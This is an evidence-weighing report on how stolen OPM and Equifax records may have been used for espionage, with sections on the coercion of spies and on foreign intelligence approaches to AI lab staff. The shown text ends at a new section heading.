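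The claim is plausible, since a clearance file could reveal an engineer's hidden connection with the government and the intruders had copied the files a year earlier. But it rests on two anonymous officials and an ambiguous word. The blogger at emptywheel doubted that the OPM files were the cause and pointed to an earlier complaint by a CIA contractor.

Repetition also made the claim seem better sourced than it was. The Washington Examiner's *Russia, China ‘aggressively’ identifying U.S. operatives* (2015) attributed it to Evanina, a named official, although the original claim was anonymous. The same article described the nature of the use as classified, so outsiders cannot check Evanina's "absolutely" either.

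A month later, the Washington Post reported, in an article reprinted by HeraldNet, that the CIA had pulled "a number of officers" from the US embassy in Beijing as a precaution. Its sources were current and former officials who all spoke anonymously, and the CIA declined to comment. At a conference that autumn, Clapper was asked whether the United States had removed agents from Beijing. He said "No" and added, "Don't believe everything you read in the media." The Hill's *Intelligence head* called this a flat contradiction of the press reports.

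Clapper spoke on the record while the Post's sources were anonymous, which normally counts in favour of his denial. But he had a strong reason to deny the story even if it was true. China knew which Americans had recently left the embassy, so confirming the withdrawal would have revealed that some of them worked for the CIA. The Post's sources had no such obvious reason to invent the story. Clapper's denial might also have been narrowly accurate if, for example, the CIA had cancelled future postings instead of recalling people. The CIA probably did change its staffing in some way, but there isn't enough public evidence to be certain.

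As a precaution, the withdrawal shows only what American officials feared, and they could have acted on that fear before China had searched any of the files. RANE's *The CIA confirmed the hacking of the U.S. Office of Personnel Management* (2015) argues only that the withdrawal suggested Washington was confident that China had the files. Its headline describes the move as a confirmation, but the CIA had confirmed nothing.

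### Officers followed from the airport

The largest group of claims comes from a December 2020 Foreign Policy article by the journalist Zach Dorfman. Three former US officials told him that around 2013, Chinese intelligence began quickly identifying undercover CIA officers who flew into countries in Africa and Europe. In some cases, Chinese operatives started following officers as soon as they cleared passport control. The surveillance was sometimes so obvious that the Americans suspected the Chinese wanted to be noticed, but at other times only technical equipment revealed it.

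The CIA was using these countries to meet and recruit Chinese officials. "We can't get to them in Beijing, but can in Djibouti", one former official said. China therefore had good reason to watch for American officers there, with or without the stolen data.

The three officials seem to have had good grounds for believing that the surveillance was real, but the evidence for how China identified the officers is weaker. Dorfman described officials as "lacking a smoking gun", and they inferred that China had combed through stolen travel data, health data and government personnel records. The inference may be right, but the evidence he reported for it is mostly that China identified the officers quickly and accurately, which it could also have done with the help of a well-placed informer.

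At least one retelling has also exaggerated this claim. Eisenman (2020), in *China Reform Monitor No. 1448*, wrote that China had identified "dozens of U.S. spies" by pairing the OPM records with other data. Dorfman gave no number for the exposed officers. He used "dozens" for CIA sources in China whom the Chinese authorities had imprisoned or killed, and he did not attribute their imprisonment or deaths to the OPM files.

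The same article reports that US officials concluded Russian intelligence had identified some of the CIA staff at the American embassy in Moscow, probably by noticing that their pay differed from that of real State Department employees. Officials thought Russia might have got this information from OPM data that China had passed on.

That theory has two problems. First, OPM found no evidence that the intruders had reached its payroll systems, and the State Department had never moved its personnel records to the OPM facility from which 4.2 million such records were stolen. The background files might have contained other clues, but they are an odd place to look for a difference in pay. Second, Russian intelligence didn't need to get the idea from China, because, according to Salon, the KGB's Totrov had used higher pay as one of his signs decades earlier.

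Russia also had other possible sources of its own. Bennett and Hennigan reported that Russian hackers had spent several months inside the State Department's unclassified email in 2014 and stolen customer data from several American banks, including JPMorgan Chase. Bank records can show who pays someone and how much. Nobody has publicly shown that Russia used the stolen bank data this way, but it seems to explain a clue about pay at least as well as the OPM files do.

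Dorfman also reported a few puzzling cases from 2012 in which Chinese and Russian operatives abroad approached the spouses of US officials whose sensitive work should have been hard to discover. Chinese operatives tried to harass and entrap one official's wife while she was with her children on a school trip to China. Dorfman's source, a former senior counterintelligence official, said foreign services usually worked out who a visitor was near the end of a trip, but in these cases the attention began at the airport. That would be consistent with someone having prepared a list in advance. However, the account rests on one person's memory of a few cases, and any such list could have come from many places.

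Chinese intelligence had stepped up its attempts to recruit Chinese American translators who worked for US agencies and were visiting family in China. American officials told Dorfman only that they wondered whether this was connected to the OPM theft. The OPM files could have made these translators easy to find, but their visa applications might also have shown where they worked.

All these stories come from one journalist, and some may share sources, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent reports.

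### Events that came before the theft

The intruders are known to have copied the background investigation files in July and August 2014, so this theft can't explain approaches to spouses in 2012 or surveillance that began around 2013. Dorfman's article introduces the spouse cases as part of what happened "after the OPM breach", but dates them to 2012 in the next sentence.

The confusion may come from the same former counterintelligence official, who said that US intelligence became aware of an initial OPM hack in 2012. But OPM first learned of an intruder in March 2014, and investigators did not find traces of the 2012 access until 2015. The official may have known something that OPM did not, or misremembered a date. Dorfman conceded that it was unclear when the compromise had happened.

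It looks unlikely that someone copied the background files earlier without leaving a trace, though OPM kept so few logs between mid-2012 and late 2013 that nobody can rule it out. In the spring of 2014, one intruder was still stealing manuals for the systems that held the files and recording database administrators' keystrokes. An intruder who had already copied the files would have had little need to do this. Perhaps a different group had copied them, or the same group was returning for newer records.

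The dates of the other thefts that officials often mention don't fit well with something that happened in 2012 either. Bennett and Hennigan placed the Anthem theft in January 2015 and the United Airlines theft in May 2015, which is late even if the intruders had been inside those networks for some time beforehand.

Travel records are a better candidate because they would explain why the surveillance started at passport control. A clearance file might suggest that an American works for the CIA, but it does not show when or where he will travel next. Two former CIA officials told Dorfman that by about 2010 Chinese security services had built databases that tracked flights and passenger lists, and that China was using them to find spies. Former officials also said that Chinese hackers had stolen biometric data, such as fingerprints, from Bangkok's international airport. A fingerprint could show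 that a visitor had once passed through Bangkok under another name.

Travel data alone would leave China with thousands of innocent passengers, so it would need another way to tell which ones to follow. The CIA's own mistakes may have given it one. Foreign Policy's *Botched CIA Communications System Helped Blow Cover of Chinese Agents* (2018), an earlier article by Dorfman, describes how China destroyed the CIA's network of sources over two years, starting in late 2010. Former officials told him that China had executed about 30 people, including some who were merely close to the sources.

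The CIA gave new sources a temporary online messaging system, meant to be separate from the main one its trusted sources used, in case a new source turned out to be a double agent. A technical error let someone who got into the temporary system reach the main one. American investigators also found digital links from the system to the US government, some of which led to parts of the CIA's own website. China's tight monitoring of internet traffic made these flaws especially dangerous there.

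It is almost impossible that the OPM theft led to these deaths, though some accounts link them, because the killings came years before the intruders copied the background files. The communications failure could also explain what happened in Africa. Once Chinese officers had identified a source, they could track that person's meetings with CIA officers. If they had photographed an American in Beijing in 2011, they could easily have recognised that person in Djibouti in 2013, even without a personnel file.

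Human sources could have done the same. Jerry Chun Shing Lee, a former CIA officer who had worked extensively in Beijing, was in contact with MSS handlers until at least 2011, according to court documents that Foreign Policy described in 2018. China paid him hundreds of thousands of dollars. He pleaded guilty in 2019 to conspiring to pass defence information to China. Former officials doubted that his betrayal alone could explain the deaths, because the CIA would not have told him who all its sources were. But he would have known many of his fellow CIA officers, and China was following CIA officers at airports. American investigators blamed the loss of the network on a combination of events, and a combination may also explain how the officers were exposed.

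One former official also said there were "strong indications" that China had shared what it learned about the communications system with Russia. Around the same time, several Russian sources suddenly cut off contact with the CIA. The reported sharing makes it more believable that China would also have passed on OPM data, but it is also another possible explanation for the Moscow exposures.

Given the dates, the stolen OPM files can't have started the pattern that officials noticed in 2013. But if China kept exposing officers after 2014, the files may well have helped it confirm suspicions that began with travel records or informers.

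### Signs that China searched the files

In 2015 Stewart complained that officials could not know whether anyone was using the files. But in 2019 he told the Committee on the Present Danger: China, a group that campaigns for a harder line on Beijing, that the Chinese could run through the stolen names "in a heartbeat". "Have we seen evidence that they've done that? Absolutely," he said. He declined to give details, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *China Using OPM Records for Spying*.

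Stewart sat on the House Intelligence Committee and could have seen classified evidence. He was also speaking to a sympathetic audience about a danger he had long stressed. But he claimed only that China had gone through the names and connected them, and did not say that it had recruited, blackmailed or exposed anyone.

This fits what officials said in 2015 about the MSS combining datasets, and what officials later told Dorfman about Chinese technology companies processing the OPM files. Sanger, Perlroth and colleagues (2018) reported in the New York Times that the theft of Marriott guest records was part of the same Chinese effort, citing two people briefed on the investigation. They added that the Trump administration planned to declassify intelligence on a Chinese database, dating back to at least 2014, of executives and of officials with clearances. Published intelligence would be much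 better evidence than a plan to publish it. Still, China probably did organise and search the OPM files, because the various accounts agree and a competent spy service would be expected to do this anyway.

In August 2018, an unnamed senior US intelligence official said there was "some correlation" between the Americans China had targeted on LinkedIn and the data from OPM (Strobel and Landay, 2018, *U.S. accuses China of ‘super aggressive’ spy campaign on LinkedIn*). China's foreign ministry called the wider accusations about LinkedIn "complete nonsense".

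This correlation is hard to interpret because the OPM files covered so many people with clearances. If they covered 80 percent of the LinkedIn users who mention a clearance, then about 80 percent of the people contacted by a recruiter who chose such users at random would be in the files, even if he had never seen them. The overlap would suggest that a recruiter had used the files only if it was clearly higher than that, or if he kept choosing people whose debts or relatives appeared in the files but nowhere on LinkedIn. The official may have had such evidence but gave no figures.

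Evanina told the same reporters that Chinese services were contacting thousands of LinkedIn members at a time. One would expect mass messaging from a service without a carefully chosen list, though different offices may work differently. Evanina's main example was Kevin Mallory, a retired CIA officer who was short of money when a supposed headhunter messaged him in February 2017. A jury convicted Mallory of conspiring to commit espionage for China. A stolen file could reveal debts like his, but Strobel and Landay mention no connection with OPM in their account of the court records.

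Officials also linked the theft to phishing, but on weaker evidence. In July 2015 Admiral Michael Rogers, the NSA's director, said the recent data thefts appeared to coincide with a huge worldwide campaign of spear-phishing, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Cybercom*. That timing does not show that the phishers used the stolen data. In one attack that month, emails that seemed to come from USAA, a bank for military families, forced the Joint Chiefs of Staff to take an unclassified email system offline for 12 days. American officials suspected Russia, and the attackers could have guessed without the stolen clearance files that military staff might use USAA.

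### Loans in other people's names

In June 2018, federal prosecutors seemed to show that criminals had the OPM data. Kariva Cross of Maryland had pleaded guilty to taking part in a fraud against Langley Federal Credit Union in Virginia. In 2015 and 2016, those involved used stolen identities to apply online for memberships, personal loans and car loans, and the credit union paid out before it discovered the fraud. The first version of the Justice Department's *Woman Pleads Guilty to Bank Fraud Conspiracy and ID Theft* (2018) described the identities as those of "victims of the U.S. Office of Personnel Management (OPM) data breach".

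Many readers took this to mean that Cross's group had stolen or bought the OPM files. That would have seriously challenged the accepted account of the theft, because Chinese intelligence would be unlikely to steal the files for small-time loan fraud. Axios' *How a loan scammer clouded the OPM breach's China link* (2018) pointed out that the United States would lose a lot of credibility if it had blamed the wrong culprit, but warned readers not to assume that it had.

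Three days after the announcement, prosecutors clarified that numerous victims of the fraud had said they were also victims of the OPM breach, but that the government was still investigating where the fraudsters had got their information. On 9 July, Assistant Attorney General Stephen Boyd wrote to Senator Warner that the original release had drawn a "premature conclusion". The victims had other things in common, including where they worked and lived, so the data might have come from another source (letter quoted in FedSmith, 2018). CU Times (2018), a trade publication for credit unions, reports that neither Cross nor a co-defendant, Marlon McKnight, explained in their guilty pleas how they had obtained the identities.

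Boyd's explanation is a good one. If someone stole a staff list from a local employer where 60 percent of the workers happened to have OPM files, about 60 percent of the people on that list would be OPM victims, even if the thief had no OPM data. We should expect a large overlap in a part of Virginia full of military and federal workers. The correction doesn't prove that the data came from elsewhere, but it makes the case very weak evidence that criminals had the OPM files.

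Earlier, in October 2015, Gerry Connolly, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, said that people had used his data "from that breach" to apply for credit cards at three banks, and that the Chinese had wanted the records to sell them. When Nextgov asked him about officials' statements to the contrary, he conceded that the attempts might have been unrelated (*Congressman*). The FBI had told OPM that it had seen no evidence of anyone exploiting the background files.

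People also had reasons to blame the breach falsely. A former analyst at US Customs and Border Protection ran up debts with three banks and a credit union, then cited the OPM theft in a sworn claim that someone had stolen her identity. She pleaded guilty in August 2019, according to the Justice Department (2019). One dishonest claim is weak evidence about the others, but it illustrates why the number of people who complain of fraud is a poor guide to what happened to the files.

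### How much can silence show?

The US government has studied the damage for years and kept its conclusions secret. Douglas Wise, who was deputy director of the Defense Intelligence Agency until 2016, told Foreign Policy that the intelligence agencies had assessed the damage from the OPM and other thefts together. He said the agencies had also changed how they screened applicants, in case China used the files to design agents who would look like ideal recruits. In April 2018, Evanina said the assessment would take 20 years.

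The lack of confirmed cases is still some evidence against such use, because secrets of this kind do leak. Within several years, journalists learned about the deaths of the CIA's sources and the failure of its communications system. In the decade since the OPM theft, none of the accounts above has identified anyone whom China recruited, blackmailed or exposed using an OPM file.

Suppose, for illustration, that each successful use of the files had a one in ten chance of becoming public within ten years, independently of the others. If China had succeeded ten times, there would be a 35 percent chance that none of those uses had become public by then. If it had succeeded 30 times, the chance would be about 4 percent. A lack of public cases would therefore be good evidence against dozens of successes, but weak evidence against a few. If each use had only a one in a hundred chance of becoming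 public, there would be about a three in four chance that even 30 successes had all stayed secret. Nobody knows the true figure, and it is surely lower for quiet uses, such as confirming the identity of a suspected intelligence officer, than for a blackmail attempt that the victim might report.

People with long access to secret information still tend to talk about what China could do with the stolen data. David Shedd, a former senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency, said in Foreign Policy's *How Chinese Espionage Eroded U.S. Power* (2026) that the OPM theft had left a deep mark on him. He said China was amassing data and "setting the stage for being able to exploit that data". His wording is weak evidence because he was explaining why he had written a book, not giving an intelligence assessment. But he did not cite a known use of the data there either.

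### Nothing specific on Equifax

No public account links the Equifax records to a particular intelligence operation. When the United States announced the charges against the four PLA officers in February 2020, officials said they had no evidence that anyone had used the data. That day, Evanina described the theft as a major "counterintelligence operation" for future use. According to Claims Journal (2020), he was most worried about people who don't work in national security, because they might not realise that someone was targeting them.

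Evanina also told reporters that China had "more than just your credit score". This is misleading if he meant the Equifax theft alone, because the intruders apparently did not get people's credit reports, but he may have meant everything China had collected. Officials usually mention Equifax as one item in a list. A senior intelligence official quoted by The Business Standard named it alongside Anthem and Marriott and concluded that "there's nothing they don't know about us". That claim is about what data China holds, and the article does not link it to any operation.

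The PLA and the MSS would have to work together to pool their records, and there is modest evidence that they can do so when it matters. A former official told Foreign Policy in 2018 that China had set up a task force from the MSS and the military's signals intelligence branch to break into the CIA's communications system. This makes sharing more plausible, but it is not evidence that anyone has combined the OPM and Equifax data.

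### Grading the claims

The grades below rate only the public evidence that someone used the OPM or Equifax data. An event may well have happened and still get a low grade if something other than the stolen data could have caused it. "Moderate" means several officials, at least one of them named, have made a claim that fits the dates. "Weak" means the claim fits the dates but depends on one or two unnamed people, is very vague, or has another good explanation. "Very weak" means the dates conflict or the people who made the claim were unsure of it. No claim is graded "strong", which would require something like a court finding or a published intelligence document.

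| Reported use | Who made the claim | Main problem | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| China sorted and searched the OPM files | Several unnamed officials; Stewart, by name | Nobody has published the evidence, and Clapper had seen no use by September 2015 | Moderate |
| Adversaries used hacked data against US operatives | Evanina, by name | He was speaking of several datasets, and Clapper contradicted him on OPM | Weak for OPM |
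| A network of engineers and scientists was compromised | Two unnamed officials | Nobody explained what "compromised" meant | Weak |
| The CIA withdrew officers from Beijing | Unnamed current and former officials | Clapper denied it, and a precaution need not follow any Chinese action | Very weak as evidence of use |
| China exposed officers in Africa and Europe | Three unnamed former officials | The pattern began around 2013, before the known copying | Very weak for OPM |
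| Russia identified CIA staff in Moscow | Unnamed officials | The clue was pay, and OPM found no sign that intruders had reached payroll records | Very weak |
| Foreign operatives approached officials' spouses | One unnamed former official | The approaches date from 2012 | Very weak |
| China tried to recruit translators | Unnamed officials | They only wondered about a link with OPM | Very weak |
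| China chose LinkedIn targets from OPM data | One unnamed official | Many people with clearances would be in the files anyway | Weak |
| Criminals used OPM data in the credit union fraud | Federal prosecutors | The Justice Department called the conclusion premature | Withdrawn |
| Criminals used Connolly's OPM data to apply for credit cards | Connolly, by name | He conceded that there might be no connection | Very weak |
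| Someone used Equifax data in an intelligence operation | Nobody has described a specific case | US officials said in 2020 that they had no evidence of use | No evidence |

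## Can personal secrets be used to force people to spy?

Nobody has publicly named an American whom China blackmailed with an OPM file. In 2015, Knake complained that "would-be spy novelists" in Washington were exaggerating the danger of blackmail. He argued that it had rarely made government employees hand over secrets, and that nobody could threaten a person's clearance with a secret the clearance authorities already knew.

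He knew of only one case of blackmail since the Second World War, that of Clayton Lonetree, a Marine guard at the US embassy in Moscow in the 1980s. A KGB officer had seduced him. The Marine commandant at the time called the harm "minimal". In more famous cases, Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI spied for money, while Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden leaked secrets for political reasons.

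### Who already knows the secret

Knake gave the example of someone who admits past drug use on the SF-86 and still gets a clearance. A foreign spy can't blackmail this person by threatening to tell the government, which already knows, but could threaten to tell a spouse, a congregation or a newspaper.

*ISCR Case No. 24-01134* (Hyams, 2025), a Defense Department clearance ruling, concerns a 58-year-old man with a scientific job at a government contractor. In 2024 he told a background investigator about a 30-day affair in 2002. Nobody else in his life knew about it, and he did not want his wife to find out. The government's lawyer argued that this left him open to coercion. Before ruling, Hyams, who decided the case, emailed the man to ask whether he would give up classified information to keep the affair secret, and he said no. Hyams disagreed with the government's lawyer and granted the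 clearance, noting that the affair was 23 years old and that the man had been candid.

Hyams was probably right about this applicant, though the emailed answer is weak evidence because hardly anyone would have said yes. But the man's honesty also put his secret on record, so anyone who stole his file would learn about the affair and that his wife did not know. The file is much too recent to have been taken in the OPM theft, but some of the records stolen in 2014 contained similar interview findings.

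Some people with embarrassing secrets clearly do get clearances. The 2025 ruling shows that Knake's view, that affairs and money problems quickly got applications rejected with "no benefit of the doubt", is too strong. If it were right, the stolen files would contain few embarrassing secrets about people who held clearances. Harvey (2017), in *ISCR Case No. 16-01436*, also found that hiding a long affair from some of his family did not make a man vulnerable. Anderson (2004), in *ISCR Case No. 02-21726*, reached the opposite conclusion about an applicant who had not told his wife about one affair and had tried to conceal his infidelity from investigators. These are contested cases, so they can't show how often people with such secrets get clearances.

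Threats to tell people outside the government sometimes work. A ruling from the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (2018) describes a man who gave his second wife $30,000 in 2004 after she threatened to tell the neighbours about his sexual conduct. He did not give up government secrets, though. Someone who spies to hide an affair risks many years in prison, and the affair would probably come out at the trial anyway. They would usually do better to confess to their spouse, but a frightened person may not realise that.

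Knake's argument also depends on the employer forgiving what it is told. Peter Debbins, a former Green Beret, admitted conspiring with Russian intelligence agents between 1996 and 2011. According to MPR News' *Ex-Army Green Beret to be sentenced for Russian espionage* (2021), his lawyer said Russian agents had threatened to expose his attraction to men. In a letter to the judge quoted by Task & Purpose, Debbins wrote, "I believe they knew". The US military then barred openly gay people from serving, so telling the Army could have ended his career.

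Prosecutors replied that he had never mentioned blackmail to the FBI. They preferred his original explanation that he was bitter about his time in the Army and considered himself a "loyal son of Russia". They may well have been right, since a defendant awaiting sentence has a strong reason to claim that someone forced him. But a man who had hidden his sexuality for most of his life might also have hidden it from the FBI. He was sentenced to 188 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Army Green Beret Sentenced for Russian Espionage Conspiracy*.

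Secrets that people keep from the clearance authorities are more dangerous, because a blackmailer can threaten to reveal both the secret and the lie. A stolen SF-86 would not contain such a secret, but a spy service could find one by comparing the form with other records, such as hotel bookings. Knake's argument does not cover these cases, nor does it apply to people who have never applied for a clearance, including most AI lab staff.

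### How often known spies were coerced

The best public figures on spies' motives come from a series of studies of Americans who spied, which a Defense Department research centre began publishing in 1992. The fourth, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017), covers 209 people who committed espionage or related offences between 1947 and 2015. Most had passed or tried to pass secrets to a foreign government, but the sample also includes people who leaked to the press or broke export laws. Herbig's team worked out each person's motives from news reports, court records and books, and grouped people by when their offences began.

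The table shows how many people had each motive. Many had more than one, so the percentages in each column add up to more than 100.

| Motive | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 41 (60%) | 58 (78%) | 37 (55%) |
| Divided loyalties | 17 (25%) | 18 (24%) | 30 (45%) |
| Disgruntlement | 17 (25%) | 22 (30%) | 20 (30%) |
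| Ingratiation | 6 (9%) | 12 (16%) | 22 (33%) |
| Recognition | 2 (3%) | 7 (9%) | 18 (27%) |
| Thrills | 10 (15%) | 10 (14%) | 5 (7%) |
| Coercion | 7 (10%) | 2 (3%) | 2 (3%) |

"Divided loyalties" means putting another country or cause ahead of the United States, and "ingratiation" means spying to please someone, such as a lover or friend. Money was a motive for 55 percent of the people in the most recent group. Herbig's summary gives this figure as 28 percent, but that is money's share of all the motives recorded.

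Knake was right that coercion is rare, but wrong if he thought Lonetree's case was almost unique. Coercion played some part in 11 of the 209 cases and was the main motive in five, all of which began before 1980. One Cold War example is Irvin Scarbeck, a State Department official whom Polish agents blackmailed over an affair with a Polish woman. Lonetree may not be a clear case of coercion. Herbig lists nobody who began spying in the 1980s as mainly coerced, so if he is in her sample, she must have recorded a different main motive for him. That would be reasonable, since the KGB used Lonetree's attachment to a woman before it threatened him.

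These totals include many volunteers, whom no foreign service had to persuade. Fischer's *Espionage by the Numbers*, written for the Defense Security Service, covers 148 American spies up to 1998 and separates volunteers from recruits. None of the 88 volunteers had been coerced. Coercion was a motive for six of the 30 people recruited by a foreign service, but money was a motive for more than half. The recruits are the more relevant group here, because a service uses stolen files to choose whom to approach.

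The one-in-five figure mostly describes the Cold War. In Herbig's data, foreign services recruited only about 16 of the 67 people who began spying after 1989, and none of those 67 was mainly coerced. With so few recruits, the data can't rule out a modest role for coercion. Even if one in ten such recruits were mainly coerced, there would be about a 19 percent chance of finding none among 16.

Herbig suggests two reasons for the decline. Communist governments in Eastern Europe lost their power over the relatives of people in the West, and Americans became more accepting of gay people, which made exposure less frightening. The first explanation is convincing, but the second has less support from Fischer, who identified six gay people among the 148 spies and found that homosexuality was not known to have been a significant factor in any of the cases.

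### Why the figures may mislead

Both studies can count only spies who were discovered. Debbins, for example, spied during the period Herbig covers, but he is missing from her figures because he pleaded guilty in 2020, three years after her report came out.

Spies missing from the record may have different motives from the known ones. Fischer found that the authorities caught almost 40 percent of volunteers in the act, but only 7 percent of recruits. Recruits have professional help, while a volunteer who telephones an embassy may be calling a line the FBI has tapped. If recruits are harder to catch, the known cases include too few of them, and therefore probably too few cases of coercion.

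Suppose 100 spies volunteered and 100 were recruited, and 20 of the recruits were coerced. Coercion would account for 10 percent of all spies. If the authorities catch 60 of the volunteers but only 20 of the recruits, and coerced recruits are as easy to catch as the others, four of the 80 spies caught will have been coerced. A study of those 80 would put coercion at 5 percent, half its true share.

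Known cases can also overstate how common coercion is. Coerced spies have more reason to confess than willing ones, which would make them easier to find, and some people may invent a threat after their arrest to get a lighter sentence. It is hard to know which bias is larger, but coercion would have to be hidden on a very large scale to rival money as a motive.

A more serious limit is that the studies count spies, not attempts to recruit them. If a service threatened 50 people and 49 refused, only one coerced spy would appear in the data. Coerced spies could therefore be rare because services seldom try coercion, or because it usually fails. The difference matters to a potential target, since even someone who refuses may lose a marriage or a career.

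The studies also mostly describe why people began spying, but a spy can be threatened later. Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, sold information to Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman who was working for a Chinese contact. Kuo paid for trips to Las Vegas and supported Bergersen's gambling. In a video the FBI secretly recorded, Bergersen said he would go to jail if anyone found out he had shared a classified report. Herbig does not report that Kuo ever used this fear against him, and gives money as Bergersen's main motive. But anyone who has taken money from a foreign intelligence service has a much worse secret than most of the secrets in an SF-86, and the service already knows it.

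### Relatives in the recruiter's country

People can be coerced through threats to their relatives even if they have no embarrassing secret, and telling an employer about the relatives does not make those relatives safer. Clearance officials have long recognised this risk. An older set of *Adjudicative Guidelines for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Information* lists close family living in a foreign country as a possible reason for concern, even if the applicant has done nothing wrong.

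Several cases are documented from the Cold War. Soviet intelligence forced Svetlana Tumanova to cooperate by threatening her relatives in the Soviet Union. Ronald Humphrey, who worked for the US Information Agency, passed documents to North Vietnam's delegation in Paris because he was trying to get his partner and her four children out of Vietnam. Pressure can also be presented as a favour. Hungarian intelligence offered to make life easier for the mother of Janos Szmolka, an American with family in Hungary, implying that it could also make her life harder. Szmolka instead worked with the FBI against the Hungarians' agent.

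China has used relatives to put pressure on people in the United States, but the best-documented cases are not about stealing secrets. In 2023 a jury in Brooklyn convicted three men over a campaign to make a former Chinese official living in New Jersey return to China. The organisers had flown his elderly father over from China to persuade him. Chinese officials willing to use this kind of pressure could also use it on someone with access to secrets.

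Apart from the reported approaches to officials' spouses, public accounts of Chinese spying on the US government describe payments much more often than threats to family. In a 2026 review of recent espionage prosecutions, the reporters Liman and Beck describe an Army analyst, Korbein Schultz, who sold information for $42,000 to a buyer probably based in China. Chinese intelligence paid two Navy sailors, Jinchao Wei and Wenheng Zhao, less than $30,000 in total. Wei was born in China, but the reporters mention no threat to relatives there. Threats may be under-reported, since a victim with family in China has good reason to keep quiet even after an arrest.

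The OPM background files would be more useful for this kind of pressure than for blackmail over secrets, because they can show which people in China have relatives with American security clearances. The foreign contacts listed in an SF-86 could also point to friends who might make an introduction. *Officials say second hack exposed military and intel data* (Bridis and Dilanian, 2015) reported within days of the first announcement that the forms could expose intelligence employees' foreign relatives to coercion. Evan Lesser, who ran a job site for people with clearances, told the reporters that nobody needs such records to blackmail someone, "but it would sure make the job easier".

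The stolen Equifax data apparently did not list relatives, so it would not show whom to threaten in China.

Having foreign relatives is still weak evidence that a spy was coerced. Fischer found that 21 of the 30 people recruited by foreign services had foreign relatives, compared with a third of the volunteers. But the relatives played no part in most of the recruitments, and most of these relatives lived in or came from friendly countries. Services may prefer to approach people who share a language with them or who travel abroad to see family. Xu's offer to Zheng, who was already planning a family visit to China, fits that pattern.

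### Debt and dismissal

Debts are less useful for blackmail than for recruitment with money, because an employer that runs credit checks probably knows about them already.

In 1958, a Soviet agent approached Nelson Drummond, a US Navy clerk, on a London street. The agent already knew that Drummond was in debt and offered him £250. Drummond spied for about five years.

Herbig found reports of trouble with debt for 68 of the 209 people, or about a third, before they began spying. For 16 people, an immediate financial crisis seems to have triggered their spying. These figures are incomplete and have no comparison group. Debt would be a modest warning sign if a fifth of similar employees also had trouble with it, but a strong one if only 3 percent did. Either way, the vast majority of people in debt never spy.

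A recruiter can also offer someone a better career. Bergersen was thinking about retiring from the government, and Kuo offered him the prospect of a partnership in a defence consulting firm. Another of Kuo's sources, James Fondren, had retired from the Air Force and was trying to start a consulting business. Kuo was his only client and paid him between $800 and $1,500 for each paper he wrote. Work like this can look respectable at first, and the recruiter asks for more sensitive information as the person comes to depend on the income.

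Someone who has just lost a job is an obvious target for such an offer. In 2025, while the Trump administration was dismissing large numbers of federal workers, CNN reported US intelligence warnings that Russia, China and other adversaries had told their spy services to look for disgruntled federal employees. Liman and Beck write that the targets included people with an "open to work" banner on LinkedIn. A source told CNN that the adversaries thought potential recruits were "at their most vulnerable right now".

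The warnings are plausible because the method is old and the opportunity is unusually good. But they show whom foreign services wanted to approach, and Liman and Beck do not describe a dismissed employee who accepted such an offer. The closest recent case they give is Nathan Laatsch, an IT specialist at the Defense Intelligence Agency. Prosecutors allege that he offered secrets to a foreign government, reportedly Germany's, because he opposed the administration. If that is true, he volunteered out of political conviction, not because of debt or a threat. His case was still under way when Liman and Beck wrote.

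The OPM files would not help an intelligence service find people who lost their jobs in 2025, because the intruders copied the files in 2014. LinkedIn banners are free to view and show who is looking for work now. The files could still help the service choose among the people it finds on LinkedIn, by showing what work they used to do and whether they had debts at the time. People who have been dismissed also no longer fear losing a clearance or a government career, so a recruiter would have more reason to offer them work than to threaten them.

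Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, said on Fox News in response to CNN's report, "These are exactly the kind of people that we need to root out." Removing employees who would sell secrets is reasonable. But Knake's argument about disclosure depends on people trusting their employer enough to tell it about an embarrassing secret or a suspicious approach, and they are less likely to do so if they expect to be fired for it.

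## How are foreign intelligence services reaching AI lab staff?

Most people at AI labs have never held a security clearance, but by late 2026 their employers were training them to recognise foreign spies. Some of the targets in the publicly known cases did not work at AI labs, and in the best-known case at a lab, prosecutors have not charged the suspect with working for a foreign government.

The broadest recent account is a New York Times investigation based on court records and more than 20 interviews. The Times found that the threat came from China, Russia, Persian Gulf states and rival companies, according to a news agency's summary, IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026).

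| Method and target | When | State allegedly involved | Legal status in early December 2026 | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False job applications to Anthropic | Disclosed November 2026 | None named | No known charges | None known |
| Phishing of AI policy experts | From February 2026 | China | No known charges | China has long denied cyberespionage |
| Approach to a Google engineer at a gym | 2026 | None named | No known charges | None known |
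| Relationship with Nvidia's chief executive | Public since November 2026 | China | No known charges; congressional committees sought testimony | He does not believe she was a spy, and China rejects the claim |
| Surveillance of Palantir staff | July to October 2026 | Russia | Igor D'iu indicted | He told police he had wanted a date |
| Recorder in an OpenAI meeting room | September 2026 | Saudi Arabia, though not in the charge | Abdulrahman Alfozan charged with one count | He pleaded not guilty |
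| Theft of Google's AI files | Verdict January 2026 | China | Linwei Ding convicted | He contested the charges at trial |

### Job applicants with false identities

When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it wrote in its filing with the US securities regulator, "We have been and expect that we will continue to be targeted" by people applying for jobs under false identities. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned that state-backed groups and competitors could pressure employees after they joined.

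Companies selling shares list almost every risk they can think of, because investors may sue over one they left out, so the warning that someone could pressure staff is weak evidence that anyone has. The words "we have been" are stronger evidence, because they describe something that already happened, and Anthropic would have had little reason to invent it in a legal document.

The quoted sentence does not give the number of false applicants, name a country or show whether any were hired. Some may not have been spies. North Korea, for example, has placed workers in remote technology jobs abroad under false identities, mainly to earn wages. An applicant might also be hiding a criminal record. The applicant's motive may matter less to a lab than it seems, since anyone hired under a false name can later sell what they see.

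### Emails in the names of real experts

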